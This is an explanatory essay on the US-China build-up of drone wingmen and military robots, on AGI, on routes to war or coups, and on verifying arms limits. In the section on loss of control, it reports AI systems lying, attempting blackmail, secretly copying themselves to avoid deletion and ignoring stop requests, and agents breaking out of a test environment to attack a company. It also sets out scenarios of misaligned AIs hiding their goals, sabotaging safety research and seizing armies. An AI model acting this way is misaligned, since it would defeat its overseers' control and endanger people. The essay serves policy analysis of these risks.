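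Drone wingmen are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force ordered its first batch from Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. A month later, an Anduril prototype fired a real missile at a digital target. The aircraft's software received the target data and a human operator authorised the shot, a step the Air Force says it will always keep. The service requested $996.5 million to buy wingmen in 2027, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors. That is about 3% of the $30.6 billion it wants for all aircraft purchases.

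Anduril says its production line can already deliver up to 150 aircraft a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. If so, one factory could build the Air Force's entire first order in a year, but the Air Force has chosen to spread that order over several years and two companies. Faster production would have put more of these aircraft in service only if the Air Force had also wanted to buy them faster.

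Outsiders have much less information about China. Beijing publishes its total defence spending but no list of drone purchases like the Pentagon's, so Reuters went through more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and company documents to find out what the Chinese military wants from humanoids.

The planned purchases Reuters found were small, on the scale of a laboratory's budget. In May 2025 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertised for one humanoid robot, with installation and training. Four months later a notice listing an email address at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main research university, sought a system to help humanoids perceive and handle objects. Reuters could not establish whether either sale went through. In June 2026 the PLA budgeted about $300,000 for equipment to collect and label the camera, radar and motion data that humanoids learn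 from. The American effort is not much bigger, and the US Army's contest covers much the same roles, including scouting, clearing obstacles and urban combat.

China's plans for military robots are more ambitious than its purchases. Researchers at the defence university modelled an assault in which six robots, some of them humanoid, join soldiers to clear a building room by room. They used equipment they thought could be available in five to ten years, and did not specify the robots' weapons or how the robots would treat civilians. A July 2025 article in *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, argued that humanoids could move from support work to fighting as a main weapon. It also discussed giving robots the authority to fire, according to *路透：解放军加快研究人形机器人军事用途*, an account of the Reuters findings in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. In December the PLA command responsible for Taiwan released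 an AI-generated video of robots overwhelming the island's defences.

By August 2026 Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, was advertising a full-size humanoid robot called Fuxi for sentry duty and patrols. A human operator can control it remotely, which avoids the hardest problem in humanoid robotics, getting the robot to make its own decisions. But a large force of Fuxis controlled this way would need many operators.

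Someone had to budget for the tenders, so they are better evidence of serious interest than newspaper articles and propaganda videos, which cost almost nothing. They could still reflect ordinary military curiosity, since armies study many weapons they never buy. The June 2026 purchase is small but the most interesting of them, because data on terrain and movement would be useful for any later humanoid, whoever built it. Collecting it now is a cheap way to prepare for a larger order without committing to one.

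An analyst who tracked only humanoid tenders could also miss a build-up of other robots, such as driverless trucks. Juo-Min Chou, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Reuters that four-legged, tracked and wheeled robots would usually be cheaper and easier to deploy in large numbers for scouting and supply.

### The parade and the American response

On 3 September 2025 China paraded new weapons through Beijing. Janes, the defence publisher, counted seven new types of drone, including some designed to fly with crewed fighters. The War Zone's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* reported that observers saw at least five of the new designs as Chinese equivalents of the American drone wingmen. One was about the size of a fighter. The parade did not show whether these aircraft work, and some may have been mock-ups.

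Before the parade, the senior US Air Force general in the Pacific said publicly that he was "not deterred", according to The War Zone's *Top USAF General In Pacific "Not Deterred" By Drones, Missiles*. But in April 2026 the New York Times reported that the parade had prompted an American response. By then Anduril had started building its wingman, the Fury, several months early at a new factory in Ohio, and the Pentagon was about to present its record request for drones.

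The parade cannot explain the American aircraft or the Ohio factory, because both were planned before it. The Air Force had paid Anduril and General Atomics to develop prototypes since April 2024, well over a year before the parade, as Aviation Week reports. Anduril announced the factory in January 2025 and planned to start manufacturing there in July 2026, according to Air Force Times. Manufacturing started in March, about four months early, and the parade explains at most that speedup. Such a speedup would fit the security dilemma, in which one side displays a weapon and the other hurries to match it.

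It may not explain even those. ARY News' *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed the American military's growing interest in drones to their success in Ukraine and Iran. Anduril also had a commercial reason to hurry, because a company with a working production line is harder to turn down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* reported that when production began, Anduril was still competing with General Atomics and the Air Force had not said how many wingmen it would buy.

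The later increase in the target is also ambiguous, since it could be a response to China or a partial return to an older plan. In September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said he wanted at least 500 wingmen in service by 2032, up from about 150 by the end of the decade. But the Air Force had once aimed for at least 1,000, before it cut the first batch to 100–150, according to Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Không quân Mỹ đặt mục tiêu có ít nhất 500 UAV*.

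Each government could honestly say that the other started it. The Americans were already developing wingmen when Chinese engineers produced aircraft that looked much like them, so a Chinese general could describe the parade as a response. According to Defence Industry Europe, the US Air Force says its wingmen will help deter adversaries by signalling how hard American airpower is to challenge. China presumably meant to send a similar message when it drove its drones past foreign cameras.

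If Americans reacted to the parade, they reacted to finished weapons rather than to a rival's factories. The claim about AGI requires leaders to react earlier, to industrial growth that could produce weapons later. The stalled reconciliation package is better evidence for that. MeriTalk lists $113.1 billion in it for the defence industrial base, including advanced manufacturing and critical minerals. That is about twice the amount for drones. The Pentagon had good reasons besides China to want the money, chiefly that the Iran war had drained its stocks of munitions. Still, the proposed funding resembles the start of an industrial race more than anything at the parade did.

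### A competition over adoption

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubts that "arms race" is the right description. He thinks the United States and China compete mainly over how quickly their militaries can adopt existing AI. He estimates that AI makes up about 1% of US defence spending, which is low for a country in an all-out arms race.

Much of what officials said in the autumn of 2026 supports him. At the October conference, Hegseth asked his staff to tell him "which rules can be signed away", and the acting Army secretary talked about opening test ranges to new companies and keeping soldiers with robotics skills in their jobs. In late August, *PLA Daily* had called on Chinese researchers to move robots from the laboratory to military training grounds. Both militaries were complaining about the difficulty of getting from a working prototype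 to a unit that can use it.

The 1% figure may not last, though. No budget line covers exactly what Scharre means by AI, but funding for drones and autonomy gives a rough idea of how spending is changing.

| | Amount | Share of the whole budget or bill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, 2026 request | $13.4 billion | Just over 1% |
| Drones and counter-drones, 2027 request | $75 billion | 5% |
| Drones and counter-drones, 2027 Senate committee bill | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |

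The categories differ, since a drone can have very little AI and the Senate bill may fund other drones under other headings. The 2027 request also includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, another 3% of the total. Scharre's figure would be badly out of date if Congress approved the full request, but still about right if it passed something like the Senate bill.

Hegseth's promise of millions of weapons also goes beyond adoption, because it sets a quantity. He expects "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", while the Army is scheduled to receive tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. The two figures may cover different years or different weapons, but only the Army's slower schedule has a contract budget.

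Even if Scharre is right about the present, AGI could turn a competition over adoption into one over quantity. Armies absorb new machines slowly because people have to write the doctrine, train the operators, repair the machines and approve the software. AGI could do much of that work. An army that can now absorb 10,000 robots a year might then absorb as many as its factories could make. If so, the slow adoption of the 2020s would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

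### What leaders believe about AGI

Helen Toner, an expert on Chinese AI policy at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that China's leaders expect AGI soon. Their public actions fit her view. The plan for 2026–2030 treats robots as a way to modernise factories over several years. The military researchers who modelled the robot assault assumed equipment five to ten years away, a normal planning horizon for people who expect engineering to progress at its usual speed. In November 2025 Wang Yonghua, of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that humanoids would still take longer to reach military use and that problems of movement, perception and intelligence remained to be solved.

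This evidence is indirect. Military researchers and industrial planners may not know what top leaders think, and leaders who expected AGI soon would have reasons to keep quiet about it. Public tenders show no crash programme, but a secret one would not appear there either. However, a very large programme would be hard to hide from suppliers and satellites.

American plans look much the same. The Air Force plans to reach 500 wingmen in 2032, starting with two designs that date from before 2026, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected AI to redesign its aircraft in 2028. The Senate committee justified its bill by citing hostile states, thin munitions stocks and slow purchasing, concerns that would be equally pressing if AI stopped improving. The $46 billion for AI infrastructure suggests that some people in the administration expect a great deal from AI, but a government could want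 that much computing power for intelligence analysis and cyber operations alone.

At least in Washington, political language about AI has changed more than budgets have. When the two governments agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI, American officials called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The names are only weak evidence, but they are roughly what Toner's view would predict, with the American government talking about superintelligence and the Chinese government talking about AI as one technology among others.

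If she is right, China's leaders could be the ones who react late and all at once. They might also order robots in large numbers without forming a view about AGI. Wang listed three conditions for humanoids to become widespread in war: technical breakthroughs, cheaper manufacturing and production on an industrial scale. If these were met, he wrote, "humanoid robots will stream onto the battlefield." AI-run industry could meet all three, and a general who followed Wang's reasoning would only need to know that the robots had become good and cheap.

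## How could a robot build-up end in war or loss of human control?

Large robot forces might sit unused for decades, as nuclear missiles have, but they could also come under the control of misaligned AI, go to war with each other, or help a few people seize power at home. Nobody has seen a robot army do any of these things, so the case for worrying rests on scenarios and arguments, along with some real accidents and some misbehaviour by AI systems that had no weapons.

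### A sudden robot coup

Greenblatt described a "sudden robot coup" scenario in an 80,000 Hours interview published in July 2025. The United States and China each build a vast autonomous force to compete with the other, and both governments are delighted with their progress. The AI systems running both armies are misaligned, but they give no sign of it until they control enough force to win. The robots then take power from both governments at once.

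Greenblatt argues that the AIs would not need to be vastly more intelligent than people, because they would already have the weapons and could coordinate far better than human troops. They might even succeed while the governments still thought their human soldiers were stronger.

Governments would presumably insist on an off switch. Greenblatt points out that a remote shutdown has to work whenever people trigger it and also resist tampering by the AI it is meant to stop, which he calls an awkward combination. Rivalry makes the problem worse because an enemy could also try to use the off switch. A general who feared Chinese hackers would therefore want as few ways as possible to turn off his own army.

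The scenario assumes that the AIs are misaligned, and some evidence suggests this could happen. Scharre's CNAS article *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI systems in tests have lied to users, tried to blackmail them and tried to secretly copy themselves to avoid deletion. Outside of tests, an AI agent deleted a Meta safety researcher's inbox and ignored her requests to stop.

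The most serious case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their closed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded later that month, Kokotajlo said the agents seemed to be pursuing only a high score. He expects later systems to have more ambitious goals because companies will train them on tasks that last months instead of hours. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. This is a forecast, and the goal the agents seemed to have in July was much narrower than ruling a country.

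The scenario also assumes that the AIs can coordinate. Greenblatt argues that human conspirators have to recruit people who may betray them, while AIs might not have that problem. His argument is strongest for copies of a single model, which might all have the same goals. An army with AI from several developers would be harder to unite.

The best reason to doubt a sudden coup is that the plot would have to stay hidden for so long. If inspectors had a 5% chance of discovering it each month, to use an invented figure, it would have only about a one-in-six chance of surviving three years of tests, exercises and repairs. But the AIs might be helping to run the inspections, and discovery would help only if the government then stopped using the robots, which would be a hard decision while a rival's robots were still on duty.

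### Handing over control gradually

Greenblatt thinks a quieter takeover may be the most plausible kind. In this scenario, AIs cure diseases and build up industry while secretly sabotaging the research that would reveal their real goals. Most people conclude that the technology turned out well, and the few safety researchers who remain suspicious can't prove anything. The AIs don't need force because people keep giving them more factories, more robots and eventually the armies. They might turn on people once people get in their way, or keep up the deception indefinitely.

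Rivalry contributes more to a sudden coup than to a gradual handover of control, because it leads governments to build robot armies and gives them a reason not to disarm. It mainly speeds up the gradual handover, since a government that kept people in charge of production would worry about falling behind. Profit and convenience could cause that handover without any rival. So a limit on military robots would do more to prevent a sudden coup than to prevent a gradual handover.

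The two stories also differ in when the AIs act. Waiting usually makes them stronger, but Greenblatt says they might move early because they worry about other AIs, worry that people will regain control, or are impatient. He hopes safety measures can improve fast enough to force a misaligned AI into a premature attempt, which people could catch and learn from. A rival country's AIs might also force an early attempt. However, a failed attempt by a robot army would do much more damage than one by a chatbot.

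### A strike before the rival is ready

War could also break out even if the robots work as intended. In the July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo includes a third world war among the main dangers of superintelligence, because the balance of power would swing sharply towards whichever country got it first. He imagines Vladimir Putin watching American companies take Russia's jobs and worrying that AI might find a counter to his nuclear weapons "any month now". A leader in that position has the motive for preventive war described earlier, to fight before the rival becomes too strong.

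The likely targets would be factories, power stations and data centres. How much the attacker had to destroy would depend on how far behind it was. If output doubles every 12 months, a leader one year ahead has twice as many robots, so the follower could draw level by destroying half of the leader's robots and factories. If output doubles every three months, a leader one year ahead has 16 times as many, and the follower would have to destroy about 94%. An attack would be most tempting early, while a limited strike could still make a difference. The attack might begin with sabotage. In one scenario from Kokotajlo's team, negotiations fail and the United States tries to degrade China's AI, perhaps by sabotaging it.

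The best reason to doubt this route to war is that the attacker would have to expect no nuclear reply. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that a strike to disarm a nuclear power was extremely unlikely to work, even with much better AI. The attacker would have to track nearly every mobile launcher and submarine in real time, then shoot down any surviving missiles. He worries more that a government might feel vulnerable anyway and so build more weapons or launch early in a crisis. He thinks China's recent nuclear build-up is partly a reaction to American drones and satellites.

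A surprise attack would also be difficult. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence saw the preparations and warned allies. AI could make such preparations easier to detect, although cyber sabotage would leave much less for satellites to see.

Scharre notes that AI might also make wars of miscalculation more likely. A rival's software is harder to judge than its hardware, so two governments with similar numbers of robots could each believe it would win.

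### Escalation faster than people can intervene

Automated forces could start a war that neither government chose. Most drones in Ukraine each need a human pilot. Scharre says that with enough autonomy, one person could launch a swarm of 100. An army with a million robots would then need far fewer operators.

There is also a humane argument for taking people out of combat. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* cites an American F-15E that Iran shot down in April 2026. The effort to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. CSIS wants robots at the front. People would first control them remotely and eventually move "onto the loop", supervising machines that act without waiting for approval.

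A defender can't pick out targets one by one when thousands of drones arrive together, so it has to automate too. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked what the Pentagon should do if competitors used machines that made bad decisions but made them faster. As both sides speed up, human supervisors understand less of what they are supervising. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that they then end up rubber-stamping the machines' decisions.

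Keeping a person in the loop doesn't fully solve the problem either. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, with people in the loop both times. According to CNAS, automation was part of the reason the operators didn't understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, the US military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion. That was feasible against Iraq, but switching off its defences would be much harder against a Chinese force that attacked at machine speed.

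Scharre compares the danger, which he calls a "flash war", to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to each other and prices collapse before anyone can step in. As an invented example, suppose a stray drone destroys one machine, and each side answers every attack within 30 seconds by sending twice as many drones. The tenth reply, five minutes later, would contain 1,024 drones. Stock exchanges can halt trading because they have authority over all the traders, but nobody has such authority over two armies.

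A war could start by mistake. American and Chinese ships and aircraft already operate close together, and if one side's machine did something strange, the other side might not know whether a government had ordered it. Scharre points out that a human crew can follow a vague instruction to defend itself without starting a war. He doubts that AI would judge the consequences as well as a human crew would.

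His main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov told his superiors that it was a malfunction, because he knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, suggested that a modern AI might have enough context to reason as Petrov did. Scharre agreed that it might, but asked how reliably it would do so. Nobody has data on real surprise nuclear attacks to train or test it on. In the 1980s, the Soviets built a system called VRYAN to predict an American attack from clues such as stocks in blood banks. KGB agents had an incentive to send in reports, so they fed it bogus data.

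The strongest objection to the flash war scenario is that physical objects take time to move. By Scharre's estimates, missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, and an exchange of missiles might take several hours. A ground invasion would take at least days. Leaders would usually have time to call each other, except in cyberspace and in clashes between machines already within range of each other. US and Chinese robots patrolling the same stretch of sea near Taiwan would therefore be more dangerous than much larger forces kept at home. The first few minutes of fighting there might do enough damage to make backing down politically difficult.

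Scharre thinks large-scale machine-speed warfare may take 30 or 40 years to arrive, mostly because armies are slow to adopt new technology. AGI could shorten that delay. He also doubts that machines will make war bloodless, because he thinks people will have to suffer before governments agree to stop. If he is right, two governments that had lost only robots might keep fighting until the war reached their cities.

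### Taking power without soldiers

A person who wants to stage a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that military robots could remove this protection, and describes four ways it could happen:

- A head of state or a general gets robots that put his orders above the law.
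- A developer, most likely the head of an AI company, builds secret loyalty to himself into military AI.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else takes control of the robots.
- A small group secretly builds a force of its own in automated factories.

Rivalry with China would make the first of these easier. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials rush to replace soldiers with robots as tensions rise. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without making clear which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey him. Rivalry could also lead a government to merge its AI companies into one secret project, which would give a few officials exclusive access to the best systems.

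Kokotajlo contrasts military robots with nuclear weapons. A president can't use a nuclear arsenal to become a dictator at home, because threatening to bomb the voters would be absurd. But robots able to control a foreign city can also be used to control the president's own capital.

Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so plotters might need only a few thousand robots out of a million.

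That comparison could exaggerate the danger, though. Other units often stay out of a coup because their officers think it has already succeeded and don't want to be on the losing side. Robots that followed the law regardless of who seemed to be winning would not stay out for that reason. A coup could therefore be harder in a country with many such robots than in one that depends on officers who are unsure which side will win.

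Forethought's argument depends on one person or a small group being able to command enough of the force, which is the easiest part to doubt. Armed forces take their command structures seriously, and the US Air Force already buys its drone wingmen from two companies. But buying from several suppliers offers less protection if they all use the same AI to design their robots, because the robots may then share security flaws.

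A coup by people also requires AI that obeys the plotters, whereas Greenblatt's scenarios involve misaligned AI. Solving alignment would prevent the robot coup he describes, but it would also give would-be dictators more reliable troops. Forethought warns that if the plotters' AI only pretended to be loyal, their coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

### Would two robot forces check each other?

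Two rival forces might be safer than one, because each could stop the other if it fell under the control of misaligned AI. This depends on whether the two forces have the same faults.

| | If the faults are unrelated | If the faults are always shared |
|---|---|---|
| Neither force fails | 64% | 80% |
| Only one fails | 32% | 0% |
| Both fail | 4% | 20% |

If the faults are unrelated, building a second force cuts the chance that every robot army in the world fails from 20% to 4%, but it raises the chance that at least one fails from 20% to 36%. When only one fails, the other can help only by fighting it, which would mean a war between robot armies. The government still in control might also wonder whether its own machines were about to turn against it too. If the faults are always shared, the second force provides no protection.

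Misalignment in American and Chinese AIs would probably be partly correlated. American and Chinese developers use different data and answer to different governments, but there are also reasons to expect them to make the same mistakes. Kokotajlo says that Chinese AI progress largely piggybacks on American progress, and both countries would be in a hurry. A training method that hid misalignment in one country could easily do the same in the other.

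If both forces failed, their AIs might still distrust each other, because any deal to divide power would face the same commitment problem as a deal between the two governments. *AI 2027* assumes that its AIs overcome this problem. If they didn't, they might fight each other, and the fighting could harm people.

A foreign army offers even less protection against a coup. China, for example, would be unlikely to invade the United States to restore constitutional government. Fear that China would attack while American forces were divided might make plotters hesitate, but they could also cite the Chinese threat to justify putting one person in charge.

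## Could the two governments agree on limits and check them?

Both governments could decide that rival robot forces were too dangerous and still keep building them, because each feared the other would cheat. That fear prevented a deal in Kokotajlo's war games. Inspections could reduce it. In the stag hunt described earlier, they might make a government more than two-thirds confident that its rival will hold back, the point at which holding back becomes its own better choice. How much inspections could help with robots depends on what the agreement limits and how quickly a government could gain by breaking it.

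### What to limit

| Limit on | What inspectors would count | How a party could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Finished military robots | Machines at bases and depots | Hide some, or refit civilian robots later |
| Factories and key parts | Plants, the robots leaving them, and stocks of warheads and military radios | Build a secret plant, or make the parts in civilian ones |
| The AI that runs the robots | Approved software, and the data centres that support it | Load different software after the inspectors leave |
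| The pace of AI development | Advanced chips and what they are doing | Hide chips, or find methods that need fewer |

A cap on finished military robots is the simplest limit to write down. Each permitted machine could carry a tag that is hard to forge, and any untagged military robot that inspectors found would be a violation. But it is hard to decide which machines need a tag, because an army's driverless truck can be identical to a supermarket's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, give a harder case in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and Perry World House. In their example, an AI-steered cargo ship could take on missile launchers and still look like any other cargo ship.

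Inspectors could check a random sample of civilian robots. If a country had secretly refitted 1% of its 10 million robots, a check of 300 would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing every refitted one. But inspectors would need to choose freely among warehouses and building sites across the whole country, and the refit would have to be visible. They would miss any robot that an army had reassigned by changing only its software.

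Factories are harder to hide than robots, and rival governments have monitored each other's weapons factories before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for more than a decade, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. They mainly checked what left the plants, so neither country had to show the other its production lines. But a robot industry might have thousands of suppliers, and most of their parts would have ordinary uses, so inspectors would do better to focus on the few things that civilian robots don't need, such as warheads, gun mounts and radios that resist jamming.

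Inspectors could check the AI that runs the robots by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a program. This would confirm that a robot had the approved software on the day of the visit. To learn what the software would do in a war, inspectors would have to study it closely, which would also reveal how the other army planned to fight. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that some agreements on AI are workable, but expects detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles.

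The pace of AI development may be the easiest of the four to monitor, because large data centres need chips that only a few factories can make and enormous amounts of electricity. Limiting that pace would do the most good before AGI. Once both countries had AI that could run factories, a freeze on further progress would not stop them from building robots with the AI they already had.

### How long would cheating take?

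Breakout time is how long a state needs to gain a militarily important advantage after it starts violating an agreement. Inspectors have to notice the violation and the other government has to respond before that time runs out.

Suppose an agreement allowed each country 100,000 military robots. A country whose factories could make a million robots a month could build another 100,000 in about three days. Inspecting its bases every week instead of every month would hardly help, so the agreement would have to cover the factories too.

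Suppose it does, and the factories make only civilian robots. If the country has 10 million of them and can refit 5% for combat, at a rate of 20,000 a day, it can add 500,000 military robots in 25 days. If inspectors come every 30 days and the country starts the day after a visit, it will finish before they return.

More frequent visits would help, but governments also take time to respond. In the table below, the rival has as many robots as the violator and can refit them just as fast, but it starts refitting 10 days after the inspectors discover the violation.

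| Time between inspections | Refitted robots when discovered | Largest lead | Day the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20,000 | 220,000 | 36 |
| 7 days | 140,000 | 340,000 | 42 |
| 30 days | 500,000 | 500,000 | 65 |

Going from monthly to daily inspections cuts the largest lead by a little more than half. Most of the remaining lead comes from the 10 days the rival takes to act. If it could act in two days, daily inspections would limit the lead to 60,000 robots. But a government that could start refitting half a million robots at two days' notice would already have the workshops, spare parts and plans it would need to cheat.

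A better way to lengthen breakout time is to slow down refitting. If an agreement kept stocks of military radios so small that each country could refit only 2,000 robots a day, refitting the same 500,000 would take 250 days, and monthly inspections would be frequent enough. The two governments could also favour specialised civilian robots, since a machine that can only stack shelves is of little use to an army. RAND recommends this for safety reasons, but warns that nearly all, if not all, comprehensive restrictions on what robots can do would threaten economic competitiveness.

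Very low limits on military robots could also make cheating more rewarding. If each side were allowed 100,000, one that refitted half a million other machines for military use would gain a six-to-one advantage. If each were allowed a million, the same cheating would give it an advantage of only 1.5 to 1. So an agreement that aimed only to prevent surprise attacks might allow fairly large forces, although those forces would be more dangerous if misaligned AI or a would-be dictator got control of them.

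### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships that they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and, separately, of its aircraft carriers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the countries agreed to build none for ten years. They also scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half-built.

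The treaty provided for no inspectors, but battleships were hard to hide. Each took about three years or more to build, in one of a few yards, and crowds came to the launch. Governments told each other when they laid down a replacement ship and how big it would be, and foreign naval attachés could check much of this. Lying about a ship's weight was easier. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to dock at Gibraltar after an explosion, and the British discovered that she was well over the 10,000 tons the treaty allowed.

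The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of individual cruisers but not how many a country could build, and it did not cap destroyers or submarines. Navies responded by building cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. The United States, Britain and Japan did not agree on totals for these smaller ships until 1930. A cap on humanoid soldiers would probably lead the United States and China to build more drones and driverless vehicles instead.

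The negotiators had also thought about conversion. Article XIV forbade governments to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for use as warships, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to six inches. In the 1930s Japan prepared in other ways, building naval support ships that yards could later turn into aircraft carriers and *Mogami*-class cruisers designed so that 8-inch guns could replace their 6.1-inch ones. Japan installed the bigger guns after it had left the treaties.

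Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired two years later. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed, and the ship entered service in December 1941. Other countries had seven years to respond between the notice and the finished ship. If a country had factories making a million robots a month when it left a robot agreement, it could more than triple a force of 100,000 within a week.

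Ratios for robots would also be harder to agree on. In 1922 the negotiators could start from existing fleets. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so the United States knew that Japan would accept 60% of the American tonnage, although Japan's delegates were asking for 70%. A ratio based on current robot numbers would soon be out of date. China might want a ratio based on manufacturing, where it leads, while the United States might want credit for better AI.

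### Why AI suits arms control badly

Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, for two reasons. Civilian and military uses look alike, so inspectors can't tell them apart without looking closely. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close look reveals far more than the inspectors came to check. Nuclear power, by contrast, is a separate industry, so an international inspector at a power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why governments let inspectors in.

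Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. Countries once deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, the superpowers had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos in remote places, while space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to create a similar difference in AI, for instance by requiring military systems to carry a digital watermark or use separate chips and networks. Members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep their access to large markets.

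This may be optimistic. Missiles became distinctive because armed forces wanted them to survive an attack. Robot makers and armies have the opposite incentive, because using the same motors and batteries in civilian and military robots is cheaper. China has already set standards to make civilian ships more useful in war. A watermark also identifies only the systems whose makers put one in. Vaynman and Volpe point out that rules adopted early can still make cheating harder later, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. But they also expect AI to cut the time needed for some conversions to military use from months to hours, which would leave inspectors much less time than they had in Iran.

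Robots would be slightly easier to limit and check than the software that runs them. Warheads and gun mounts are physical objects, so an agreement limited to such parts could avoid some of the dead zone. But it would not cover the robots that repair runways and carry fuel, or an army's AI.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It is a story presented as a recommendation to governments, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". The plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, instead of the single year it might otherwise take.

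The agreement depends on knowing where the chips are. *Introducing Plan A*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that each country would put its chips in declared data centres with monitoring equipment. Auditors would check the equipment, and auditors at the chip factories would make sure that new chips also went to declared data centres. The United States could then be confident that it could see what at least 98.5% of China's chips were doing, and China would know nearly as much about American chips.

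For AI development, 1.5% of China's chips staying hidden seems manageable. Work that would take all of the country's chips a month would take the hidden ones more than five years, unless their owners found much more efficient methods. The same success rate would be far less reassuring for robots, because inspectors who accounted for 98.5% of a country's 80 million robots would still miss 1.2 million.

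Under the plan, the United States has 80 million robots in 2032, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The plan's terms include special economic zones for the new industry, a limit on growth of fourfold a year, and permits that cost about $200,000 per robot. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* also describes limits on new robots and an auction of permits. The LessWrong reviewer largely endorses the plan but has doubts about how governments would negotiate such terms.

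A limit on all robots has a big advantage over a limit on military robots, because nobody has to decide which robots are military. But the fourfold limit would still allow fast growth. If it applies to the number of robots, that number could double every six months, faster than most forecasts for the early years of automated industry. The high price of permits suggests that buyers would want even more robots. A permit would cost $200,000, twice as much as the robot in Davidson and Hadshar's example, and a company that secretly built robots without permits would save that amount on each one.

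Plan A would therefore slow a robot build-up but still leave one possible. According to the 80,000 Hours introduction to its July interview with Kokotajlo, the economy would still roughly double every year under the plan, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. If 5% of 80 million robots were suitable for combat, the United States could refit 4 million. That would take 200 days at 20,000 a day, but a country with so many robots could probably open more workshops and finish sooner.

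The plan does try to prevent one side from racing ahead in AI after a breakdown. Its enforcement method is called "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Buteau describes the aim as a system in which no state could safely turn a large computing cluster into a sudden superintelligence project. It is less clear that this would deter a state from converting robots. Destroying data centres might cripple the AI that managed an army's factories and supplies, but robots with their own chips could keep fighting.

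*AI 2040 Plan A* doesn't treat success as certain. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven of the obstacles and failures it discusses, including the collapse of the first treaty and verification research that proves harder than expected. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project announcement adds a political obstacle. The scenario depends on American leaders seeing AI and rivalry with China as a single problem by 2028, and the commenter doubts that most politicians think that way.

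Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan confuses a shared interest with a bargain both sides would keep. Washington and Beijing could both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects sites linked to the military, and how to divide the gains. He is right that a good way to count chips doesn't settle those disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly objects that the agreement mainly provides transparency and leaves the bans to whoever has more bargaining power.

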